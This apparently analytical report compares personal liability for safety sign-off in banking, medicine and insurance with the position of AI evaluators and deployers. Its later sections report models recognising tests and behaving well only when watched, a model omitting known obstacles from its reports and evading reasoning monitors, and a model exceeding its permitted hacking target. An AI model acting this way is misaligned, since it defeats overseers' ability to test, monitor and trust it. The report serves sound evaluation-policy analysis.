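After the 2008 crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because responsibility for most decisions was spread across committees. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later expanded to most financial firms, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager, but must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove their innocence but dropped the idea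 before the regime started.

The regulators have punished few people for failures of supervision. The case closest to a safety sign-off is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB. In April 2018 the bank moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. Before the move, the supplier had written to TSB about its readiness. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed the supplier and its reliance on subcontractors. Unlike an outside evaluator, he ran the work and could have asked the board to delay.

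In the authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms may hesitate to criticise a regime to the regulator that enforces it, though, and the survey did not measure whether banks had fewer failures. Every large bank came under the regime at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group.

In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping senior managers' personal duty in place. The proposals included removing the legal requirement for firms to certify less senior staff every year and reducing the number of appointments that regulators must approve in advance. The regulators planned to finalise the first changes in 2026.

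### Why the results differ

Liability seems to have helped most where people already knew a better way to work or could easily find one. Hospitals could buy oximeters, and doctors in a state with poor care could copy doctors elsewhere. Damage caps changed how much a mistake could cost, but nobody learned from them how to avoid one. Where nobody knows which precautions work, professionals who fear liability can only guess, and they often add tests or paperwork.

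Liability's effect also depends on whether anyone can tell whose mistake caused the harm. A patient with a misplaced breathing tube deteriorates within minutes, with one doctor standing beside her, but a catheter infection may appear days later, after a dozen people have touched the catheter. *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk* (Black, Wagner and Zabinski, 2017) compared injuries with claims in Florida and Texas and found that hospitals with more preventable injuries also faced more claims. Claims therefore partly reflect how safe a hospital is, even though most injured patients never sue. Sage and Underhill argue that liability cannot improve a doctor's behaviour unless she believes that good care prevents lawsuits. She may not notice a link that is visible across hundreds of hospitals.

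Finally, the liable person must be able to change the work. An audit partner can order more checks or qualify the report. TSB's chief information officer could have pressed the supplier harder, but a hospital doctor cannot hire more nurses or buy better catheters. Sage and Underhill cite decades of research tracing most medical errors to how hospitals organise care rather than to individual inattention, and add that most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups.

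Zabinski and Black's study only partly fits this account, because injuries rose even where patients rarely sue and no single doctor was in control. If damage caps did cause that rise, it is more likely that hospitals spent less on safety than that individual doctors became less careful.

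## Who pays, and what malpractice reform changed

Damage caps may have had such weak effects because the law can hold an individual liable while an insurer or employer pays almost the whole bill.

### What doctors pay themselves

The best evidence comes from Texas, where insurers must report the malpractice claims they close. In *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments*, Zeiler, Silver and colleagues (2007) examined 9,525 claims against doctors that ended in a sizeable payment between 1990 and 2003. The doctor added money beyond what the insurance covered in only 62 of them (0.65%). Half of those doctors paid $54,000 or less, though ten paid at least $300,000.

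In total, doctors paid $11.8 million above their policy limits, while their main insurers paid about $2.4 billion. Texas had about 23,000 practising doctors in 1990 and more later, so these payments averaged at most $37 a year per doctor. Doctors paid about the same amount in deductibles, the first part of a claim that some policies require the doctor to pay.

Doctors paid an average of about $1,240 above the limit across all 9,525 claims. If the evaluator in the earlier example expected to lose that much instead of $5 million, and still gained $50,000 by approving, she would never have a financial reason to refuse to sign.

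Doctors had this protection even though the median policy covered only $500,000 per incident and almost a third covered $200,000 or less. Patients usually settled for whatever the policy would pay. In the 31 cases where a jury awarded more than five times the policy limit, patients collected 24% of the award on average, and only one doctor contributed. Insurers paid above the limit more often than doctors did, partly because a Texas insurer that rejects a reasonable settlement may owe the whole verdict.

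Lawyers' customs also protect doctors. The law professor Tom Baker interviewed injury lawyers in Connecticut and found that many were reluctant to take "blood money", meaning money from a defendant's own pocket, unless the defendant had behaved very badly or had deliberately bought too little insurance. *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up study of Texas, again describes doctors' own payments as rare and usually small. Zeiler and colleagues looked for signs that patients punished underinsured doctors and found none.

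A doctor can limit her liability by buying a small policy, and her injured patients bear the cost. Doctors facing birth-injury claims, which tend to be the largest, carried less insurance than other doctors.

Texas may be unusually favorable to defendants, because its law protects a family's home from most creditors. The data also omit uninsured doctors and those employed by the University of Texas, which insures its own doctors. But personal payments are so rare that the conclusion would hold even if another state had several times as many.

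### Premiums, records and fear

Insurers could still reward careful doctors by charging them lower premiums. *Limits of liability and Texas tort reform*, a guide from the malpractice insurer TMLT, explains that premiums typically depend on where a doctor works and on her specialty, with her own claims among several other factors.

Insurers have a statistical reason not to base premiums on a doctor's past claims, which mostly reflect luck. Texas doctors had about 2.7 large paid claims per 100 doctors in 1990. At that rate, 76% of doctors would have no such claim in ten years, and neither would 57% of doctors who were twice as dangerous.

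A doctor's past claims give an insurer some information about her risk of future ones. David Studdert and colleagues reported in 2019 that about 2% of American doctors accounted for 39% of paid claims over 13 years. Some of those doctors were in specialties where patients sue often, but an insurer could reasonably charge a doctor more after her third claim.

Premiums can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of care, and such increases don't teach surgeons how to operate more safely. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study of Texas medical malpractice claims* (2005) reports that neither larger payouts nor larger jury verdicts caused the sharp premium increases of the early 2000s.

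The burden on the doctor is mostly the lawsuit itself. Seth Seabury and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the average American doctor spends nearly 11% of a 40-year career with an open malpractice claim. Since 1990, insurers have had to report every payment made on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before letting a doctor work there and every two years afterwards. Teresa Waters and colleagues found that fewer claims ended in payment after the data bank opened, especially small ones. Doctors seem to have fought claims they would once have let the insurer settle.

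Insurance covers none of this. The American College of Physicians (2014) acknowledges that doctors worry about liability even in states with strict limits on lawsuits.

### How companies protect their officers

Company officers have two layers of protection. One is indemnity, the company's promise to pay an officer's legal costs and often any settlement. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, allows this if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company's interests, or at least did not harm them. If the company sues the officer, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the company can pay the officer's legal costs but generally not the damages, since it would be paying itself.

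Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance is the second layer. It reimburses the company for indemnifying its officers, and pays an officer directly when the company cannot, for example because it is bankrupt. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but only once a final court ruling establishes it, so a defendant who settles may keep her cover.

In 2006, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner reported finding 13 cases in about 25 years, including Enron and WorldCom, in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. Outside directors do not run the company, so an officer who approved a dangerous release might fare worse. But the study shows how well the two layers of protection work, even when the sums are enormous.

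These protections would weaken Tsetis's proposal to make AI executives liable, because the company or its insurer would normally pay ordinary damages for carelessness. Legislators who want an officer to pay have to forbid others from paying for her. British financial regulators do this for fines, so TSB's former chief information officer could not pass his £81,620 penalty to the bank or an insurer. In the United States, the SEC usually requires people who settle to promise not to seek reimbursement for civil penalties. A ban on all protection would go much further, because the cost of her own defence could ruin an officer even if she won.

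### Insurers and AI

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers began to end this default coverage in 2025 and 2026.

The widest change is to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business that injures people, damages property or defames someone. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three forms. One removes cover for physical harm and for injuries such as defamation, another removes cover only for injuries such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work. One lawyer told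 Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

These forms affect deployers more than evaluators, because general liability policies often exclude professional mistakes anyway. An evaluator needs professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), and an officer needs directors and officers (D&O) insurance. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for both. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that it applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. The insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse lists other excluded claims, including those over statements about AI and over demands to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks. Almost any claim against someone for signing an AI safety statement would fall under these exclusions.

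AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also drafted wording that restricts AI claims, according to *AI Exclusions* in the insurance trade magazine Rough Notes. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (November 2026), Lucas warned insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional policies. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI evaluators have lost cover or failed to get it.

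Insurers worry less about one bad decision than about thousands of identical ones. Lyons gives the example of a factory vision system that wrongly passes an entire defective production run. Insurers can absorb unrelated accidents because only a few happen each year, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from all its users at once. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

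So far insurers are acting mostly on fear of future losses rather than on claims they have paid. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described claims to date as very limited. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. For example, if an engineer uses a language model to summarise test results and misses a cracked beam, her insurer might argue that the claim arose out of AI. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) suggests that policyholders, and even insurers, may not always know which systems meet a policy's definition of AI.

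Other insurers are offering AI cover. In September 2026 Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology E&O policies cover AI, and CFC added AI cover for financial institutions, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). The start-up Armilla sells dedicated AI insurance with Lloyd's of London, and Munich Re has its own product. Lyons compares this to how insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber insurance.

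The evaluator's behaviour could change sharply in the meantime. In the earlier example, losing insurance that paid nine-tenths of her loss would cut the risk she accepts from 20% to 2%. She would go from far too lenient to too strict. An insurer that tested her work before selling her a policy would be more useful than either arrangement, but it would need a way to judge AI evaluations, and there are few past claims to learn from.

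### Safe harbours for following guidelines

Several reforms are meant to change what the law requires of doctors, who is liable for a mistake, or whether compensation depends on fault. A review for MedPAC (2010), which advises Congress on Medicare, classed most of them as less tested than caps on damages, and the evidence still comes from a few places.

A safe harbour protects a doctor who followed a specified guideline. If the guideline says that a patient with ordinary back pain does not need a scan in the first six weeks, a doctor who waits can rely on the guideline in court even if the patient turns out to have a tumour. This should reduce defensive testing and encourage doctors to follow good guidelines they now ignore.

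Allen Kachalia and colleagues estimated what such a rule would have done in Oregon, in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014). They reviewed closed malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked whether a guideline applied, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether the result would have been different. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, gives the counts:

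- 3 claims would have moved in the doctor's favour;
- 14 would have moved against the doctor, because the doctor had not followed the guideline;
- in 41, the patient would have escaped harm if the doctor had followed it.

The blog gives a total of 970 claims, which would put the first group at 0.3%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* gives 1%, so the researchers probably calculated that share from a smaller set of claims they had examined in detail. Either way, a safe harbour would have protected very few of the doctors patients sued.

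That makes sense, because a doctor who follows a good guideline is less likely to injure anyone, and many claims concern things guidelines hardly cover, such as surgical technique. The figure of 14 claims also depends on how legislators write the rule. If patients may use a guideline as evidence against a doctor who ignored it, the safe harbour adds liability as well as removing it. Maine tried a version in the 1990s that only doctors could use, but they hardly ever invoked it, and the state found no measurable effect on claims or premiums.

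The 41 avoidable injuries are the best argument for the rule, but the Oregon study assumed that doctors would follow the guidelines and could not test whether a safe harbour would persuade them to. Its reviewers also knew the outcome of each case. Because the study looked only at claims, it could not measure needless scans of patients who never sued, and reducing those scans might be the greatest benefit of a safe harbour.

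### From local to national standards

There is much better evidence on the change from local to national standards of care, because many states made it at different times. The old locality rule judged doctors by local practice. Frakes explains in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* that the patient also had to find a local doctor to testify, and few doctors wanted to testify against a colleague they might meet again.

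That 2013 study compared each state's rates of various treatments and tests with the national rates. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap shrank by 30% to 50%. If a state had 30 caesareans per 100 births and the national figure was 20, a change of that size would lower the state's rate to between 25 and 27. A state with a rate of 10 would rise to between 13 and 15.

In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes and colleagues found that local surgery rates also converged on the national rate, especially in rural counties. A rural doctor who had compared herself with two colleagues now had to consider what surgeons did nationwide.

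National standards moved practice towards whatever was usual nationally, so doctors did more in some states and less in others, and did not become less defensive overall. If most American doctors order a needless scan, a national standard leads the others to order it too. But the change was much larger than the effects of caps, which were small and conflicting. This supports Frakes's view that the legal standard matters more than the cost of a lawsuit.

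In 2013, Frakes found no change in patients' health. He and Jena later used finer measures of care and found the large improvements in low-quality states described above. The two results can both be true if the extra procedures had little effect on average health while better basic care prevented particular injuries. Neither study measured how much compensation patients received, though ending the local-witness rule should have made valid claims easier to bring.

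### Making the hospital liable

Under enterprise liability, patients sue the hospital instead of the doctor. A hospital can change staffing, equipment and training, and it sees enough accidents to learn from them. At the Texas rate of claims, a hospital with 400 doctors would face about 11 large payments a year, and a hospital twice as dangerous would face about 22. An insurer could identify the more dangerous hospital within a year or two, but could not identify the more dangerous doctors in a decade.

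The Clinton administration considered the idea in 1993 but dropped it after doctors' organisations objected, partly because they feared that hospitals would tell them how to practise. No American state has replaced doctors' liability with it for all doctors, so the evidence comes from systems that adopted it for other reasons.

England's National Health Service has paid negligence claims against its hospital doctors since 1990. In a survey of 204 hospital doctors, published in 2013 by Osman Ortashi and colleagues, 78% said they practised defensively and 59% said they ordered unnecessary tests. The survey has the same weaknesses as the Pennsylvania one, and the doctors could still face complaints to their licensing regulator. But their answers are hard to explain if fear of paying damages is the main cause of defensive medicine.

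The military hospitals that Frakes and Gruber studied are a better test, because a soldier's wife who sues over her care on a base sues the government, not the doctor. Doctors there still gave more care and more tests to patients who could sue, so some defensive practice survives even when the employer pays. A paid claim can still lead to a review of the doctor's care and a mark on her record, and explaining an injury to a lawyer is unpleasant.

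Researchers have not isolated the effect of enterprise liability on injuries. It should help compensate injured patients, since a hospital can usually pay far more than a $500,000 policy would, but I know of no study that compares payments before and after a switch to enterprise liability.

### Disclosing errors and offering compensation

Hospitals traditionally said little after an accident, on their lawyers' advice. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating injuries reported by staff and telling patients what had happened. The hospital apologises and offers compensation if the care was unreasonable; otherwise it explains why the care was reasonable and defends itself in court.

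Kachalia and colleagues compared Michigan's claims before and after the programme in 2010:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.4 years | 0.95 years |

Monthly spending on compensation and on legal costs each fell by about 60%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan near the end of the study period. Lower payments could mean fewer patients were hurt, or that injured patients accepted less than a court would have awarded.

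A later test in Massachusetts covered two teaching hospitals and two community hospitals. Michelle Mello and colleagues reported in 2017 that 91% of the incidents did not qualify for compensation, usually because the care had been reasonable or the harm was not serious enough. The median payment was $75,000, and only 5% of incidents led to a claim or lawsuit. The following year Kachalia's team compared the hospitals with similar ones and found that claims and legal costs improved at some and worsened at none. The Massachusetts results therefore support a weaker conclusion than Michigan's, that a hospital can admit its mistakes without causing a surge in lawsuits.

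Openness could make care safer by revealing mistakes. After a Chicago hospital adopted a similar programme, staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports, according to a 2016 study by Bruce Lambert and colleagues. More reports are useful only if the hospital fixes the causes, and there is little direct evidence that patients suffered fewer injuries. The effect on defensive testing is largely unstudied.

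People who admit mistakes need some protection from the consequences. An Oregon task force recommended that hospitals experiment with rules on what to tell patients, and in 2013 the state set up a voluntary system for resolving injuries outside court. Cases that go through it are exempt from reporting to licensing boards and the national data bank, according to Physicians Insurance's *Oregon Legislative Update*. The exemption makes doctors more willing to take part, but it also makes it harder for a doctor's next hospital to learn that the doctor has injured several patients.

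### Compensation without fault

No-fault schemes pay injured people whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974. Injured patients receive treatment, rehabilitation and up to 80% of lost earnings, and in return they cannot sue for ordinary damages. Until 2005, some patients had to show that a doctor had made an error.

The scheme compensates far more people than malpractice law does, but usually pays them less. Still, Marie Bismark and colleagues found that most patients whose injuries probably qualified had not claimed, and that elderly, Māori and Pacific patients were especially unlikely to claim.

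Medical injuries seem no rarer in New Zealand than elsewhere, and not much more common. Peter Davis and colleagues found that about 13% of hospital admissions there in 1998 involved an injury caused by care, within the range of similar studies in Australia and Britain, where patients can sue. The studies counted injuries in slightly different ways, which could easily hide a modest effect of liability.

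Abolishing lawsuits did not end defensive medicine either. In interviews by Wayne Cunningham and Susan Dovey, New Zealand doctors said they practised defensively because they feared complaints, which can lead to public findings and discipline. Until 1997, doctors also had reason to fear prison, because prosecutors could charge them with manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors brought several such cases before Parliament changed the law to require a major departure from proper care.

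Virginia and Florida adopted much narrower schemes in the late 1980s, when obstetricians were struggling to buy insurance. They cover babies with severe brain or spinal injuries caused by lack of oxygen or physical force during birth. Participating doctors and hospitals pay yearly fees into a fund that pays for the child's lifelong care, and the family generally gives up the right to sue. Insurance for obstetricians became available again in Virginia, which was the scheme's main purpose.

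The fund avoids most of the cost of a trial, but families can still wait or be refused. Some parents argue that their child does not qualify, so they can sue for more. In 2021 the Miami Herald and ProPublica reported that Florida's fund had built up almost $1.5 billion while parents fought it over wheelchairs, medicines and nursing. The legislature then raised the one-off payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000 and changed how the fund is run.

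Neither state's scheme gives doctors a strong reason to prevent injuries, since a participating doctor pays the same fee whatever her record. Virginia's regulators are supposed to review the care in each case, but a legislative audit in 2002 found that the reviews had achieved little. The schemes cover too few births for researchers to detect a change in the rate of injuries, and there is little evidence on how obstetricians' use of tests and caesareans changed.

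### The reforms compared

| Reform | Defensive practice | Injuries | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbours for following guidelines | Not measured | 41 Oregon injuries were avoidable if doctors had followed guidelines; no proof that a safe harbour would make them | In the Oregon estimate, 14 claims moved towards patients and 3 towards doctors |
| National standard of care | Doctors moved towards national practice, doing more in some states and less in others | No change in overall health; fewer injuries where care had been poor | Not measured |
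| Hospital instead of doctor liability | Persists in English and US military hospitals | No good test | Probably fuller, because hospitals can pay more; not measured |
| Disclosing errors and offering compensation | Largely unstudied | More incident reports in Chicago; little evidence on injuries | Faster in Michigan, with lower total payments; fairness to patients unclear |
| No-fault, New Zealand | Persists, because doctors fear complaints | Similar to countries where patients can sue | More people eligible, smaller sums, many never claim |
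| No-fault, birth injuries in Florida and Virginia | Little evidence | Too few cases to tell | Lifelong care for a few families, with disputes over who qualifies and what the fund covers |

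## What carries over to people who evaluate or deploy AI

Liability did the most good in other professions where people already knew a better way to work, soon found out whether they had got it right, and could change what they did next. Anaesthetists with oximeters met these conditions, but an AI evaluator meets them in only part of her job. She can learn within minutes whether a safety filter blocks a forbidden request, but she may never learn whether a model would sabotage a user's code when nobody was watching.

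No court seems to have ruled on an AI evaluator's negligence, and nobody appears to have measured how evaluators respond to legal risk. The best guide is the evidence on doctors, auditors and certifiers, which applies to the extent that their work resembles AI evaluation.

### What counts as a careful evaluation

When a patient sues, other doctors can testify about what they would have done, but AI evaluators are only beginning to agree on what is normal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, assessed OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release on 17 November 2026. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio says it aims to follow AEF-1, a new standard for transparent independent assessments. A court could treat AEF-1 as evidence of good practice, but a standard for running and reporting assessments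 openly does not settle how many tests are enough.

Models are also becoming harder to measure. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold rise in a year, so tests that were demanding last winter may be easy now.

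Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. Many important tasks also have no answer key, so people have to grade them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Other experts might have graded them differently, and no automatic check could show who was right.

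People can disagree about results even when the tasks are checkable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time is robust but the horizons are less so. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

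With an error that large, a model measured at 27 hours might really be at 12 or 62. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, two careful evaluators could put the same model on opposite sides of the line. An evaluator who feared a lawsuit over a missed danger would have good reason to choose the higher figure.

### The UK's hardest hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier networks contained a weak point for models to find, but this one had none. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

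*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer. An evaluator who had used Zero Energy to conclude that OpenAI's models could not attack a well-defended network would have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol but wrong about its successor.

AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access than it had intended. If a specialist institute can make such a mistake, a court would struggle to treat every flawed test as negligence. The error made the attack easier, so it could only have overstated the danger, and AISI still judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability. Other errors, such as a broken tool that the model needed, would make a dangerous model look harmless. If courts punish only missed dangers, evaluators have a strong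 reason to look for errors that hide danger and little reason to look for errors that exaggerate it.

AISI ran the models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so it measured the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

### Why passing a test may not prove safety

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

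Simple statistics support the caution. If a model fails at a rate f, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. So 1,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Readers need to know n to make that calculation, but two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra did not give the number of items in a test of how often the model made things up.

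A 0.3% failure rate matters much more for a model than for a doctor. A careless surgeon harms her own patients, but surgeons in other hospitals don't repeat her mistake at the same moment. OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra to all its ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days, and to companies that build on its models. If ten million people each gave a model one task a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day, all covered by one sign-off.

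Scale also makes frequent, visible failures easier to correct. Somebody would notice 30,000 failures on the first day, and the developer could correct the model for everyone at once, whereas changing the habits of 30,000 doctors takes years. This doesn't help with a single catastrophe. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without one.

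These sums assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe but said that making tests more realistic was urgent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

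A low rate of test mentions is not necessarily reassuring. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just be less likely to show it.

A made-up example shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose 10 of 100 models would misbehave in real use, and the test catches every one of them that does not recognise that it is a test. If none recognises it, all 90 models that pass are safe. If eight of the ten recognise it and behave well during the test, 98 models pass and eight of them are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models falls only from 10% to 8.2%.

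Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not help if the same eight models recognised them all as tests. An evaluator who fears a lawsuit may run them anyway, because a court can count them. More realistic tests, monitoring of real use and research into models' internal workings might all help, but nobody yet knows which would work. Liability encouraged anaesthetists to buy a device that already existed, but evaluators would have to find something new. If the model of their incentives is right, they would often choose the paperwork instead.

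OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An evaluator who uses such a model to help run her tests could sign a report that leaves out a test the model failed to complete. In his commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar alignment scores from one model to the next mean evaluators are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting these findings frankly, particularly since liability could make doing so riskier.

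### Feedback, evidence and power

An auditor knows within about a year whether a company she doubted has gone bankrupt. Feedback on filters is faster still, because users often find ways around them within days of a release. But feedback on the worst dangers may come only once, or never. Models also change so quickly that a lawsuit over one version could end long after the developer had replaced it. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later.

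Harm from an AI agent may be easier to trace than harm in a hospital, because a developer can record each step the agent takes. It is much harder to show that an evaluator's carelessness contributed, because no one can tell from the log of an attack what further testing would have found.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. When METR assessed how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A liable evaluator would need to be sure she could use such evidence in her defence, and a court could probably order its release under seal. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.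 Courts are generally reluctant to find a professional negligent for choosing an interpretation that competent colleagues share, so an evaluator in METR's position might be hard to sue successfully.

SecureBio's assessment is a good test of whether an outside evaluator can change a product. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but the filters can fail, so the fix added a second layer of protection.

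SecureBio had no power to stop the release, and no law made it liable for missing the problem, but it found the flaw and the developer fixed it, which is what supporters of liability want. One good result does not show that voluntary testing is enough, since OpenAI chose to give access and to act on the findings. But liability could slow down this kind of cooperation. An evaluator worried about being sued might ask a lawyer to read her preliminary findings before sending them, and in an 18-day assessment a week's delay could leave the developer no time to make the repair.

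Insurance is the other large difference from medicine. Most doctors can buy it, but more insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, which could leave an evaluator without cover.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

There is direct evidence about deployers, at least in radiology. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that an AI had found the problem, and others that the AI had missed it too. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, gives the share who held the radiologist liable:

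| | AI found the problem | AI missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

When jurors read that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Bernstein warned in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without using AI.

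The team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, asked 282 people about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she read it both before and after. Nearly 75% blamed the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53% blamed the one who read it twice, although both missed the bleed. With about 140 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

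The participants all judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most claims never reach a jury. Every case involved a missed danger, so the experiments cannot show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm, and they did not measure what radiologists do.

Still, a radiologist who knew of the results would have a reason to stop overruling the AI when it reports a danger. Suppose it flags 200 scans, of which 100 are false alarms. She correctly dismisses 90 of the false alarms but also dismisses two real bleeds. If she stops overruling the AI, those two patients get treated and 90 others have unnecessary follow-up tests. That may be a good exchange if the follow-up is a second scan, but it is a much worse one for a suspected lung cancer, where the next step may be a biopsy that can collapse a lung.

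The incentive reverses when the AI reports that a scan is normal. Agreeing with it gives a radiologist some legal protection, so a tired one may look less carefully. Hospitals would have a good reason to measure and publish their tools' error rates, which would also help patients. But they would have less reason to avoid a tool that raises many false alarms, since jurors forgive doctors who overrule it.

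Reading each scan twice, first without the machine, might prevent some mistakes, because a radiologist who has already formed her own view is less likely to defer to it. This takes extra time, though, and a glance recorded as a full reading would look the same in the file.

In a 2024 legal analysis, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed American court decisions about injuries involving software, hardly any of which concerned modern AI. Patients who sue a software maker often have to identify a specific defect, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain the system. Doctors who relied on the software are judged by the usual standard of whether a reasonable doctor would have done the same. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to supervise a tool more closely when its errors are more likely, harder for staff to catch or more harmful, and to negotiate with developers over who pays. This advice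 directs effort to where the danger is greatest, whereas the jury experiments give radiologists a reason to record the same second look at every scan.

### A prediction for each signer

The forecasts below assume a law that makes individuals liable for careless sign-off, allows insurance and indemnity, and leaves courts to decide what counts as careful.

A company officer would probably ask more subordinates to sign statements to her and would keep more thorough records, as chief executives did under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Her company would usually pay any damages, so she would have little financial reason to delay a profitable release. The best evidence against this forecast is that audit partners became stricter after they had to sign their own names. The TSB case also shows that an officer who ran the work can face a penalty that nobody else may pay.

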